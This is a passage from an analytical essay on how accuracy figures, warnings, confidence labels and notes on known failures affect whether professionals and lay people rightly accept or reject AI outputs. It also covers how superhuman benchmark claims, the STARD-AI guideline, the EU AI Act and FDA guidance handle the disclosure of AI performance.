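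The AMA's demand for performance data could help the second doctor more. A doctor on trial could use the data to show that many of the system's flags are false, and Bernstein's participants were more lenient when they knew this. The same data would help the patient's lawyer if the system's flags were usually right.

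## Which ways of stating performance help users reject wrong outputs?

Warning professionals that a system makes mistakes may lead them to reject more of its right outputs as well as more of its wrong ones. The EU's AI Act partly relies on the idea that such warnings make people question a system more. It expects people who oversee high-risk systems to understand the systems' limits and stay aware of the human tendency to over-rely on them.

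The radiologist in the earlier example is right in 80% of cases and the system in 90%, with independent errors. In 100 cases, the system alone is right 18 times and she alone is right eight times. If she normally follows the system in every disagreement, but a warning makes her keep her own answer in a randomly chosen tenth of them, she gains 0.8 right answers per 100 cases and loses 1.8. If the system were right in only 70% of the type of case she is reading, she would gain 2.4 and lose 1.4.

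A warning that only lowers reliance therefore helps people who were deferring too much and harms everyone else. With the 90% system, the warning helps her only if it affects her more when the system is wrong than when it is right. If it reduces how often she switches to wrong advice by ten percentage points, it is worthwhile only if it reduces how often she switches to right advice by less than about 4.4 points.

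### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. For the first 60 pictures, an AI system's verdict appeared above the image. The verdict was wrong for ten of these pictures, all with the same 60:40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without AI.

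In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%. The table shows how often participants in each experiment misclassified the kind of picture on which the AI was wrong. (The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.)

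| Experiment | What participants read about AI | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
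| 3 (243 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI advice in either phase | 4% | 6% |

According to the abstract, the first experiment showed that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. The averages are in that order, but the difference between the two wordings was far from significant (p = .997 in the second half of the assisted phase). That p-value includes a strict adjustment for multiple comparisons, but it would still be about 0.4 without it. Judging by the published averages and their spread, the error wording could have prevented up to 19 percentage points more errors than the accuracy wording, or up to 5 points fewer.

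Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group with no information, and only in that same half of the phase (p = .022). Without the adjustment, the "80% correct" group would also have differed significantly from the group with no information. Perhaps either figure made students somewhat more careful, and the experiment was too small to show whether the wording matters. Even this is tentative, because when Vicente and Matute accounted for which colour signified disease, the overall difference between the groups in the assisted phase was not quite significant (p = .068). They write that their main result nevertheless survived this check.

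Students' estimates of the system's error rate don't explain the pattern either. Afterwards, those who had read "80% correct" thought it had been wrong 35% of the time, while those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%. The group given no information made the most accurate estimate, 22%, but had followed wrong advice most often. People can evidently have a good idea of how often a system fails without knowing which of its outputs to reject.

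Earlier experiments also had conflicting results on whether wording matters. In 2005, Lacson and colleagues had people look for a target letter among other letters with the help of an automated aid. Vicente and Matute report that it mattered whether the aid was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. They also report that Kim and Song found no difference between "80% accuracy" and a "20% error rate" in *The effect of message framing and timing* (2020), and neither did a 2023 follow-up in which 120 people chose items for surviving in a desert. Kim and Song did find that people accepted an AI system's suggestions more readily when they heard nothing about its performance than when they heard any figure.

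If so, an accurate figure of 80% can work as a warning however a seller words it. This is compatible with the speed-dating experiments, where only the stated accuracies of 90% and 95% made people follow the model more. But Kim and Song's results concern acceptance in general, so they don't show whether the people who heard a figure became better at rejecting bad suggestions or just rejected more suggestions overall.

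### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute's second experiment replaced the percentage with a general warning. All participants read that AI systems can help reduce human error, and half also read that such systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. On the pictures where the AI was wrong, the warning reduced errors from 30% to 17% (p = .005).

In the third experiment, the same warning made almost no difference while people had AI advice. Warned participants made errors on 32% of these pictures and unwarned ones on 35%. A rough average of the two experiments, weighted toward the more precise one, gives a benefit of about 9 percentage points, but the true benefit could be close to zero.

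The third experiment also included people who worked without AI, and they misclassified only 4% of the same pictures. The warned participants therefore made about eight times as many errors on them as they probably would have made alone. AI helped with the opposite 60:40 split, where its advice was right. People without AI got 13% of those pictures wrong, compared with 5% of warned and 3% of unwarned participants. Over all 60 pictures, people were about 97% accurate without AI and about 94% accurate with it, whether or not they were warned. The system was 83% accurate, so people deferred to it more than they should have, and the warning did very little to reduce this.

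Vicente and Matute see more benefit in the second phase, after the AI was switched off. Unwarned participants kept repeating its characteristic mistake significantly more often than people who had never had its advice, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so it isn't clear that the warning was responsible. The second experiment had a similar result, with 14% errors compared with 28%.

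None of the three experiments found that warnings or error rates made people reject noticeably more correct outputs. But correct advice was easy to recognize for anyone who looked carefully, since people working alone in an earlier study of the same kind misclassified at most 6% of the pictures. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can't check the advice at a glance, and a warning may lead her to reject correct advice that she needed.

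Something similar may have happened in a harder task. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 lay people classify 216 images, first alone and then, in a later session, with what they thought was AI advice. Some judged whether pictures were real or computer-generated, and others sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to 45% before recovering. One group read that the AI was very good at the task, might still make some errors, and was worth using. The other group read the same information and was also advised to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors, and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

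| Group | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Told to stay sceptical | 34.3% | 74.4% |
| Given information only | 34.8% | 74.0% |

(Two other tables in the article have the columns for switching and not switching reversed, which would mean that people preferred wrong advice to right advice.)

According to the abstract, the sceptical instruction worsened performance. Those switching rates barely differ, so the article's later description of no change, with a small tendency to do worse, is more accurate. A finer analysis used *d*′, a measure of how well people tell two categories apart. Right advice raised *d*′ by about 1.4 in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the other, while wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 and 0.68 respectively. Sceptical participants therefore gained slightly less from right advice, and there was no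 clear evidence that they resisted wrong advice better. The results favoured the sceptical group in only one of the study's four versions, a laboratory task in which people sorted shapes, and favoured the other group in the online version of the same task.

This is consistent with Vicente and Matute's second experiment, because Peters and Scharlau's comparison group had also read that the AI could make errors. A first mention of errors may help even if a stronger reminder adds nothing. Timing could also matter, because Peters and Scharlau's participants read the instruction once, before 216 decisions. The researchers suggest that a disclaimer that stays on the screen might work better.

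Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a disclaimer with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice with a standing disclaimer, another saw it with uncertain words highlighted, a third got advice that led towards an answer without stating it, and the fourth saw ordinary advice.

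The three interventions could reduce overreliance, but mostly by reducing reliance in general, including on good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. That is encouraging for a measure that is so easy to add, but each person answered just two of those questions, so the result may depend on the particular questions used. The implied answers helped people keep their own correct answers in both tasks but took much more time. Participants tended to gain more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones.

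General warnings can also make people distrust a system that deserves their trust, or fail to stop them from following wrong recommendations. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model, even though they could see how it performed. Vicente and Matute also cite a study by Vered and colleagues in which participants learned about a system's limitations and possible sources of error but still followed its wrong recommendations.

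### Confidence in each output

A confidence score can be high for one output and low for the next, unlike a general warning. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time could, in principle, follow a system when it is 95% confident and keep her own reading when it is 60% confident. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that outputs with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time.

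In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to advice when its confidence labels are sometimes misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The label was accurate on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. It was misleading on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five.

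Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with helpful labels and by only 2 points on the seven with misleading ones. They mostly did what the label suggested. When they started with the right answer and the AI's advice was wrong, they were much more likely to accept the advice if the AI's confidence was high. When they started with a wrong answer and the advice was right, they accepted it more often than not if the confidence was high, but usually rejected it if the confidence was low, by a ratio of about six to one on the researchers' measure.

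The label was right for only eight of these 15 puzzles, but people still acted on it. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed when the AI's confidence was misplaced, because they rated advice with helpful labels as more useful. The difference was tiny, 2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale, and the misleading labels still did harm. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount misleading confidence figures, but they found out after every decision whether the system had been right.

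The experiment is good evidence that confidence displays can create both overreliance and underreliance in the same user within minutes. It doesn't show that labels are better than no labels, since nobody saw advice without one. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so some of the difference between 20 points and 2 may come from the puzzles themselves.

Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes made better decisions when an AI system appeared more confident than it should have been. Deliberately exaggerating confidence can help users who give good advice too little weight, but it also makes confident mistakes harder to resist. A professional who must answer for the decision would also reasonably want to know that somebody had adjusted the confidence figure.

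The score also has to measure confidence in the answer. The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment instead marked words that the language model had chosen with low confidence. It had the least effect on reliance of the three interventions and made people think worse of the advice. Even a good score can become misleading in a new setting, as the threshold for flags did in London, so a hospital would have to check the score's calibration on local cases.

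### Showing where the system fails

Another way to separate outputs is to tell users which kinds of case the system gets wrong. Suppose a system is right in 90% of all cases, but in only 66% of an easily recognised fifth of them and 96% of the rest. The radiologist is right 80% of the time on both kinds. If she knows only the system's overall figure, she does best to follow it whenever they disagree, which makes her right 90% of the time. If she knows the figure for each kind of case, she can follow the system on the ordinary cases and her own judgment on the difficult fifth, which makes her right 92.8% of the time. In that fifth, she will still reject some right outputs, but about twice as many wrong ones.

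Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, compared ways of stating an AI's accuracy with 225 online workers, who identified fake reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone. Others had an AI system and read that it was 90% accurate. A third group had the same system and read the same figure, but also saw notes beside some items giving the AI's accuracy on items of that type. The notes appeared on 10 of the 30 items, which came from two groups where the AI did much worse than usual. The 90% figure therefore probably overstated the AI's accuracy on the items participants saw.

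The notes could raise the accuracy of people working with the AI, because people corrected more of its failures on the items with notes and relied on it more for the other items. Relying on it more for those other items makes sense, because a system whose errors are concentrated in known places is more accurate than its average everywhere else. A blanket warning, if it has any effect, makes people rely less on those outputs. The notes didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, which is another reason not to judge such measures by trust ratings.

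The benefit depended on whether people could already see the failure, and on whether they could find the right answer once they knew the AI was probably wrong. A general practitioner may learn that a system is poor at diagnosing a certain rare disease and still have no better diagnosis to offer, although she could at least refer the patient. Each version of each task had only 25 participants, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

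*To Err Is AI!* (2024) had less success with an exercise in which people examined a system's weaknesses before using it. The results didn't support the researchers' hypotheses, and the researchers warn that seeing the weaknesses may give users a lasting low opinion of the system and lead them to rely on it too little. The difference may be because Cabrera and colleagues' participants saw a note when it applied to the item in front of them, whereas people who have completed an exercise must remember what they learned and decide when it applies.

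Evidence within an answer can also help users tell good outputs from bad ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from language models. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. But users still have to read the sources, because legal research tools can misdescribe real cases.

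On this evidence, notes about where a system fails and confidence scores that are accurate on local cases best help users tell right outputs from wrong ones. Error rates, general warnings and instructions to be sceptical mostly lower reliance, if they change behaviour at all. These measures are most useful where a user can easily check the output, or where she is more accurate than the system and should defer less anyway. An error rate doesn't show a doctor which output to override, though it has other uses, such as helping jurors judge a doctor who overrode the system.

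All the experiments so far in this section used lay people, and professionals might respond differently because they are better able to act on a specific warning. The little evidence available from doctors shows a similar pattern. The video about the pitfalls of medical AI had no detectable effect on radiologists' errors, whereas physicians reasoned better when they saw a traffic-light colour for each of ChatGPT's recommendations, along with a benchmark score.

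An experiment could show three groups of radiologists the same outputs but give each group a different message: an overall accuracy figure, a general warning, or a note on the types of image where the system often fails. Researchers would first have to identify those types. The outputs would need to include planted errors, as well as enough correct outputs to measure how often each message leads radiologists to reject correct ones.

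## What should reports of superhuman performance disclose?

A system can be more accurate than a doctor overall and still be wrong in most of the alarms she has reason to doubt. Suppose 3% of a clinic's patients are ill, and the system flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 97% of healthy ones (its specificity). Of every 1,000 patients, 30 are ill, and the system flags 27 of them, along with 29 of the 970 healthy ones. So 29 of its 56 alarms are false, a false discovery rate of about 52%. Three of the 944 patients it clears are ill, a false omission rate of about 0.3%.

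A seller could truthfully call this system 97% accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would score just as high, as with the 99% claim for detecting falls.

Now suppose a doctor at the clinic correctly identifies 80% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones. She is right about 95% of the time, so the system outperforms her. If her errors are independent of the system's within each group, the system is right in 64% of their disagreements. But it is right only 16% of the time when it raises an alarm for a patient she considers healthy, compared with 95% when it clears a patient she considers ill. If she knew only that the system was more accurate, she would have the same reason to defer in both cases. If she also knew the two error rates, she would have reason to doubt its alarms much more than its all-clears, although she might still order another test if the disease is dangerous.

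These figures change with the share of patients who are ill. That share is often much higher in test sets than in an ordinary clinic, because researchers need enough ill patients to measure sensitivity.

| Patients who are ill | System's accuracy | False discovery rate | False omission rate | Alarm right when the doctor thinks the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 7% | 4% | 73% |
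| 3% | 97% | 52% | 0.3% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 97% | 87% | 0.05% | 3% |

On a test set where 30% of patients are ill, the doctor should usually believe an alarm she disagrees with. Fewer patients are ill at her own clinic, so she should usually doubt such an alarm there, even though the system is just as sensitive and specific. A report should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the share of ill patients in the test, so that a hospital can work out the error rates for its own patients.

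### Who the humans were

Whether a system counts as "superhuman" depends on which people it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, used specialists, about three quarters of whom had doctorates, and gave them questions in their own fields. A system could easily outperform the general sample of adults and still do worse than the specialists.

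*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan research experiments, used a stronger human baseline. Its 24 experts had worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They had the same computing budget, time limit and code-writing AI model as the AI systems. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. If two experts are equally skilled, the better of their attempts would on average beat two thirds of attempts by such experts, so a system that matched this baseline would be better than a typical expert.

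A reader can't tell these baselines apart unless the developer describes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemical or biological agents. Under it, developers should describe the people in the comparison, how they were recruited, what they scored, how their test differed from the AI's, and how the testers got them to perform at their best. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Developers should also report the exact model version, the number of test questions and a measure of uncertainty.

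Applied to medicine, these rules would have required Microsoft to state prominently that the physicians in its first comparison were generalists working without references. But the rules only cover how developers report a test, so a company could follow them all and still choose a weak baseline.

Developers' reports have only partly met the standard, even in the field it was written for. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with three reports that leading developers published that spring. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The reports came out before the standard, so they show what developers disclosed without being prompted by it, and later reports may be better.

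A human score also means little when experts disagree about the right answers. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 models that convert text into numbers so that computers can compare meanings. On 14 of 26 tasks, the models scored outside the range of uncertainty around the human score, often where the people who labelled the data disagreed. A model may outscore people on such tasks because it has learned quirks in the labels. A report of superhuman performance should therefore state how often qualified people agree with the answer key and with each other.

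### Whether the test measures the job

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences to examine their construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A benchmark for "medical reasoning" has low construct validity if a model can do well by listing every medical test it knows.

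Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity. About a third compared models with a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a small lead over doctors is due to chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

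In their checklist, Bean and colleagues ask developers to define the ability they are testing, state what the test leaves out, and choose questions that represent the whole task. Their example is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't show how well a model handles larger ones. Similarly, a high score on published diagnostic puzzles wouldn't show how well a model handles other kinds of cases.

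Developers should also disclose whether the questions were public before they trained the model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that many claims of beating experts rest on tests whose answers have been online for years. A doctor taking the same test for the first time has no such advantage. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another voluntary reporting checklist, includes trial runs to calibrate the baselines and checks for this kind of exposure.

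### Reporting guidelines in medicine

Medical researchers have had reporting checklists for decades. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adapts one of them to studies of how accurately AI systems diagnose disease. More than 240 people took part in agreeing on its contents. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study plan that follows the guideline, it has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four are revised. The new and revised items cover the data, the AI system and how researchers evaluated it, and possible bias against some groups of patients.

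The older checklist already called for a table comparing the test's results with patients' true conditions. From that table, a reader can calculate all the error rates in the example above. But few busy doctors will do so, and the rule for titles and abstracts is much weaker. The first item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* calls for at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract, so an abstract that reported only "97% accurate" would satisfy it.

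Two other guidelines cover what happens when professionals use the system. CONSORT-AI (2020) applies to randomised trials. Researchers who follow it state which version of the system they tested, what skills its users needed, how people and the system interacted, and what they learned from analysing its errors. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, small-scale use with real patients, including how users behave and whether the system suits their work. Together they would correct the most common gap in superhuman claims, that the system was tested without the professionals who would use it, but they apply only if the developer runs such a study.

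Journals can require authors to follow these guidelines, but the guidelines have no legal force and don't cover advertisements, so a company can publish a complete article and still advertise its most favorable figure.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the measures used, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state its performance for particular groups of people. *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy and directs the Commission to encourage better benchmarks. Under *Article 14*, overseers should know a system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, and developers must let them override its outputs.

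These rules would correct some important omissions. For example, a seller who knew that new scanning equipment could change how often a system raises an alarm would have to tell the hospital. But the Act doesn't specify which measure of accuracy sellers must declare, and it doesn't require them to describe the humans a system was compared with. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* urges developers to avoid "misunderstandings or misleading statements", but recitals only help to interpret the law.

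The duty concerning automation bias may be especially hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts the duty mainly on developers and doesn't adequately address how working conditions and a system's design cause people to over-rely on it. A developer could meet the duty with a paragraph in a manual, even if a hospital using the system gives its radiologists too little time to check the outputs.

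None of the three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older system without ever receiving the new instructions.

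Medical devices may be exempted from all of these duties. The political agreement that preceded the regulation kept them in the high-risk category, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). But Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate Commission proposal that would exempt them from the high-risk requirements, though the Commission could restore some later. The Act's list also covers systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not the ordinary AI research assistants that lawyers use.

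### American rules on decision support

In the United States, a developer's duties depend on whether its software counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. One criterion excludes software that analyses medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), so a mammography system remains a device. A program that suggests diagnoses from written records can qualify if, among other things, a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

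According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that, to meet that last condition, the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and how the developer built and validated the software. These details would help a doctor see when the software was tested on patients unlike hers. The FDA doesn't ask for a human baseline or a false discovery rate, and its guidance is not binding.

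In January 2026 the FDA replaced its earlier guidance with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Previously, software had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* reports that the FDA now won't enforce that requirement when only one option is clinically appropriate. This spares developers from inventing poor alternatives, but a doctor who sees a single recommendation has nothing on the screen to compare it with. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency made the change without asking for public comment and that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

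### Accuracy labels in a simulated market

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested what people do with disclosures. They borrowed the economic idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Their 330 lay participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin growth was cancerous, whether a loan application should succeed or whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They then learned whether the answer was right and earned a small bonus if it was.

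Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. (One sentence in the article has bad systems wrong 15% of the time, but the payments make sense only if they were right that often.) Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others could see each system's accuracy in an earlier test, but a third of the bad systems scored as high as the good ones on it. Those high-scoring bad systems resemble a product that does well on a benchmark and fails in ordinary use.

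| Bad systems in the market | Expected accuracy when choosing at random | Expected accuracy when choosing a high score | Extra right answers per ten decisions among people who saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The scores didn't significantly change how often people used AI, but they changed which systems people chose. In the market with three bad systems, seeing the scores cut the odds of choosing a bad one by about 90%. In the other two markets, it cut those odds by more than half. An incomplete disclosure can therefore help a lot when most products are sound. In the worst market, three of the four systems with high scores were bad. Participants would have done better answering for themselves, since the researchers expected them to be right about 55% of the time, but they still used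 AI too often.

Another 30 people in the worst market also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right per ten than people who saw nothing. But they used AI for only 57.7% of their decisions. *When Life Gives You AI* calculates that this cost them an average of 147 of the game's coins, or about five right answers out of 30.

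Participants chose a system and had to accept its answers, so the experiment is better evidence about buyers than about doctors or lawyers deciding whether to contest an output. Participants also learned after every decision whether it was right, which few buyers do.

### One claim, rewritten

Kelly and colleagues' screening study would support the headline "AI finds more breast cancers than human readers". A fuller statement might read:

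Google's mammography system, with its threshold set on data from 2016, read past scans of 115,973 women in British breast screening. It flagged 54.1% of the cancers found at screening or in the following 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, who worked in ordinary screening. The system also flagged 5.7% of women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the reader. About six in seven flags were false for both. About 8 in every 1,000 women the system cleared had cancer. In two London services in 2023, it flagged nearly twice as many women as on the older scans until the team reset its threshold. These figures are for the system alone and do not show how readers perform when they see its flags.

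The false-alarm figures follow from the headline results, which don't state them. The system flagged 6.5% of the women, which with these error rates means that about 1.7% of all the women had cancer. The number of false flags can then be calculated from that share, for the system and for the reader.

The system found more cancers because it flagged more women, and its flags were about as likely to be false as a radiologist's. A radiologist who hears only that it finds more cancers might give its flag more weight than a colleague's. Knowing how often both kinds of flag were false would help her, but she would learn even more from a count of how often the system was right when it disagreed with a reader, split by which of them had flagged the scan, as in the study from Singapore.

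Researchers have tested only some parts of such a statement on people making decisions.

| Part of the statement | Who asks for it | Tested on users? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | AI Act, STARD-AI | Yes, mostly on lay people |
| The humans and their working conditions | STREAM | No known test |
| Separate rates of false alarms and misses | STARD-AI, as a table of results | Only on mock jurors assigning blame |
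| Patients and intended use | STARD-AI, AI Act, FDA guidance | No known test |
| Known failures | AI Act, CONSORT-AI | Yes, on lay people, as notes beside the affected items |
| Version | STREAM, CONSORT-AI | No known test |
| Results with professionals using the system | CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI | No known test |

The untested parts include the human baseline, on which any claim of superhuman performance depends. Nobody seems to have checked whether specialists trust their own judgment more after learning that the system beat only generalists, though they would have good reason to.

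### Would disclosure help?

Many professionals will never read a statement like this. Under the AI Act, the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, and a radiologist may never open them. Even readers of the original research may read only the abstract, which is why McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) examined abstracts separately in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*. The abstract of the Boston study of o1-preview, for instance, leaves out the exceptions to the model's success.

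Disclosure can still help if someone other than the professional reads it. A hospital's buyers can reject a product, and a lawyer can use its error rates in court. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to cleaner restaurants. But they also cite public report cards in health care that led providers to select patients with the score in mind. AI companies could likewise choose test patients on whom their systems do well, so a published score needs a description of how the developer chose the cases. For the professional, Erlei and colleagues recommend putting a short disclosure next to the decision. Participants in Cabrera and colleagues' study saw notes about likely failures in the same place.

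Even a full statement gives only averages. The false discovery rate in the rewritten claim comes from past British screening and may not hold elsewhere. A hospital can replace it with a local figure fairly quickly, because doctors normally investigate alarms anyway. The clinic in the opening example would need about 96 alarms to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points, which it would see in about 1,700 patients. Counting local misses takes much longer. Local averages can also hide types of cases where the AI performs poorly, so professionals would still have to check doubtful cases.

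The most serious objection is that frank disclosure could make people reject good outputs. A doctor who reads that 52% of alarms are false may start to ignore them. Yet a patient at that clinic has a 48% chance of being ill after an alarm, compared with 3% before it. For every 1,000 patients, the doctor would disagree with 33 alarms, and by checking them she would find about five ill patients she would otherwise have missed. Whether that justifies 28 unnecessary checks depends on the disease and the test. To let her judge, the report should state how many ill patients the system finds that doctors miss, as well as the false discovery rate.
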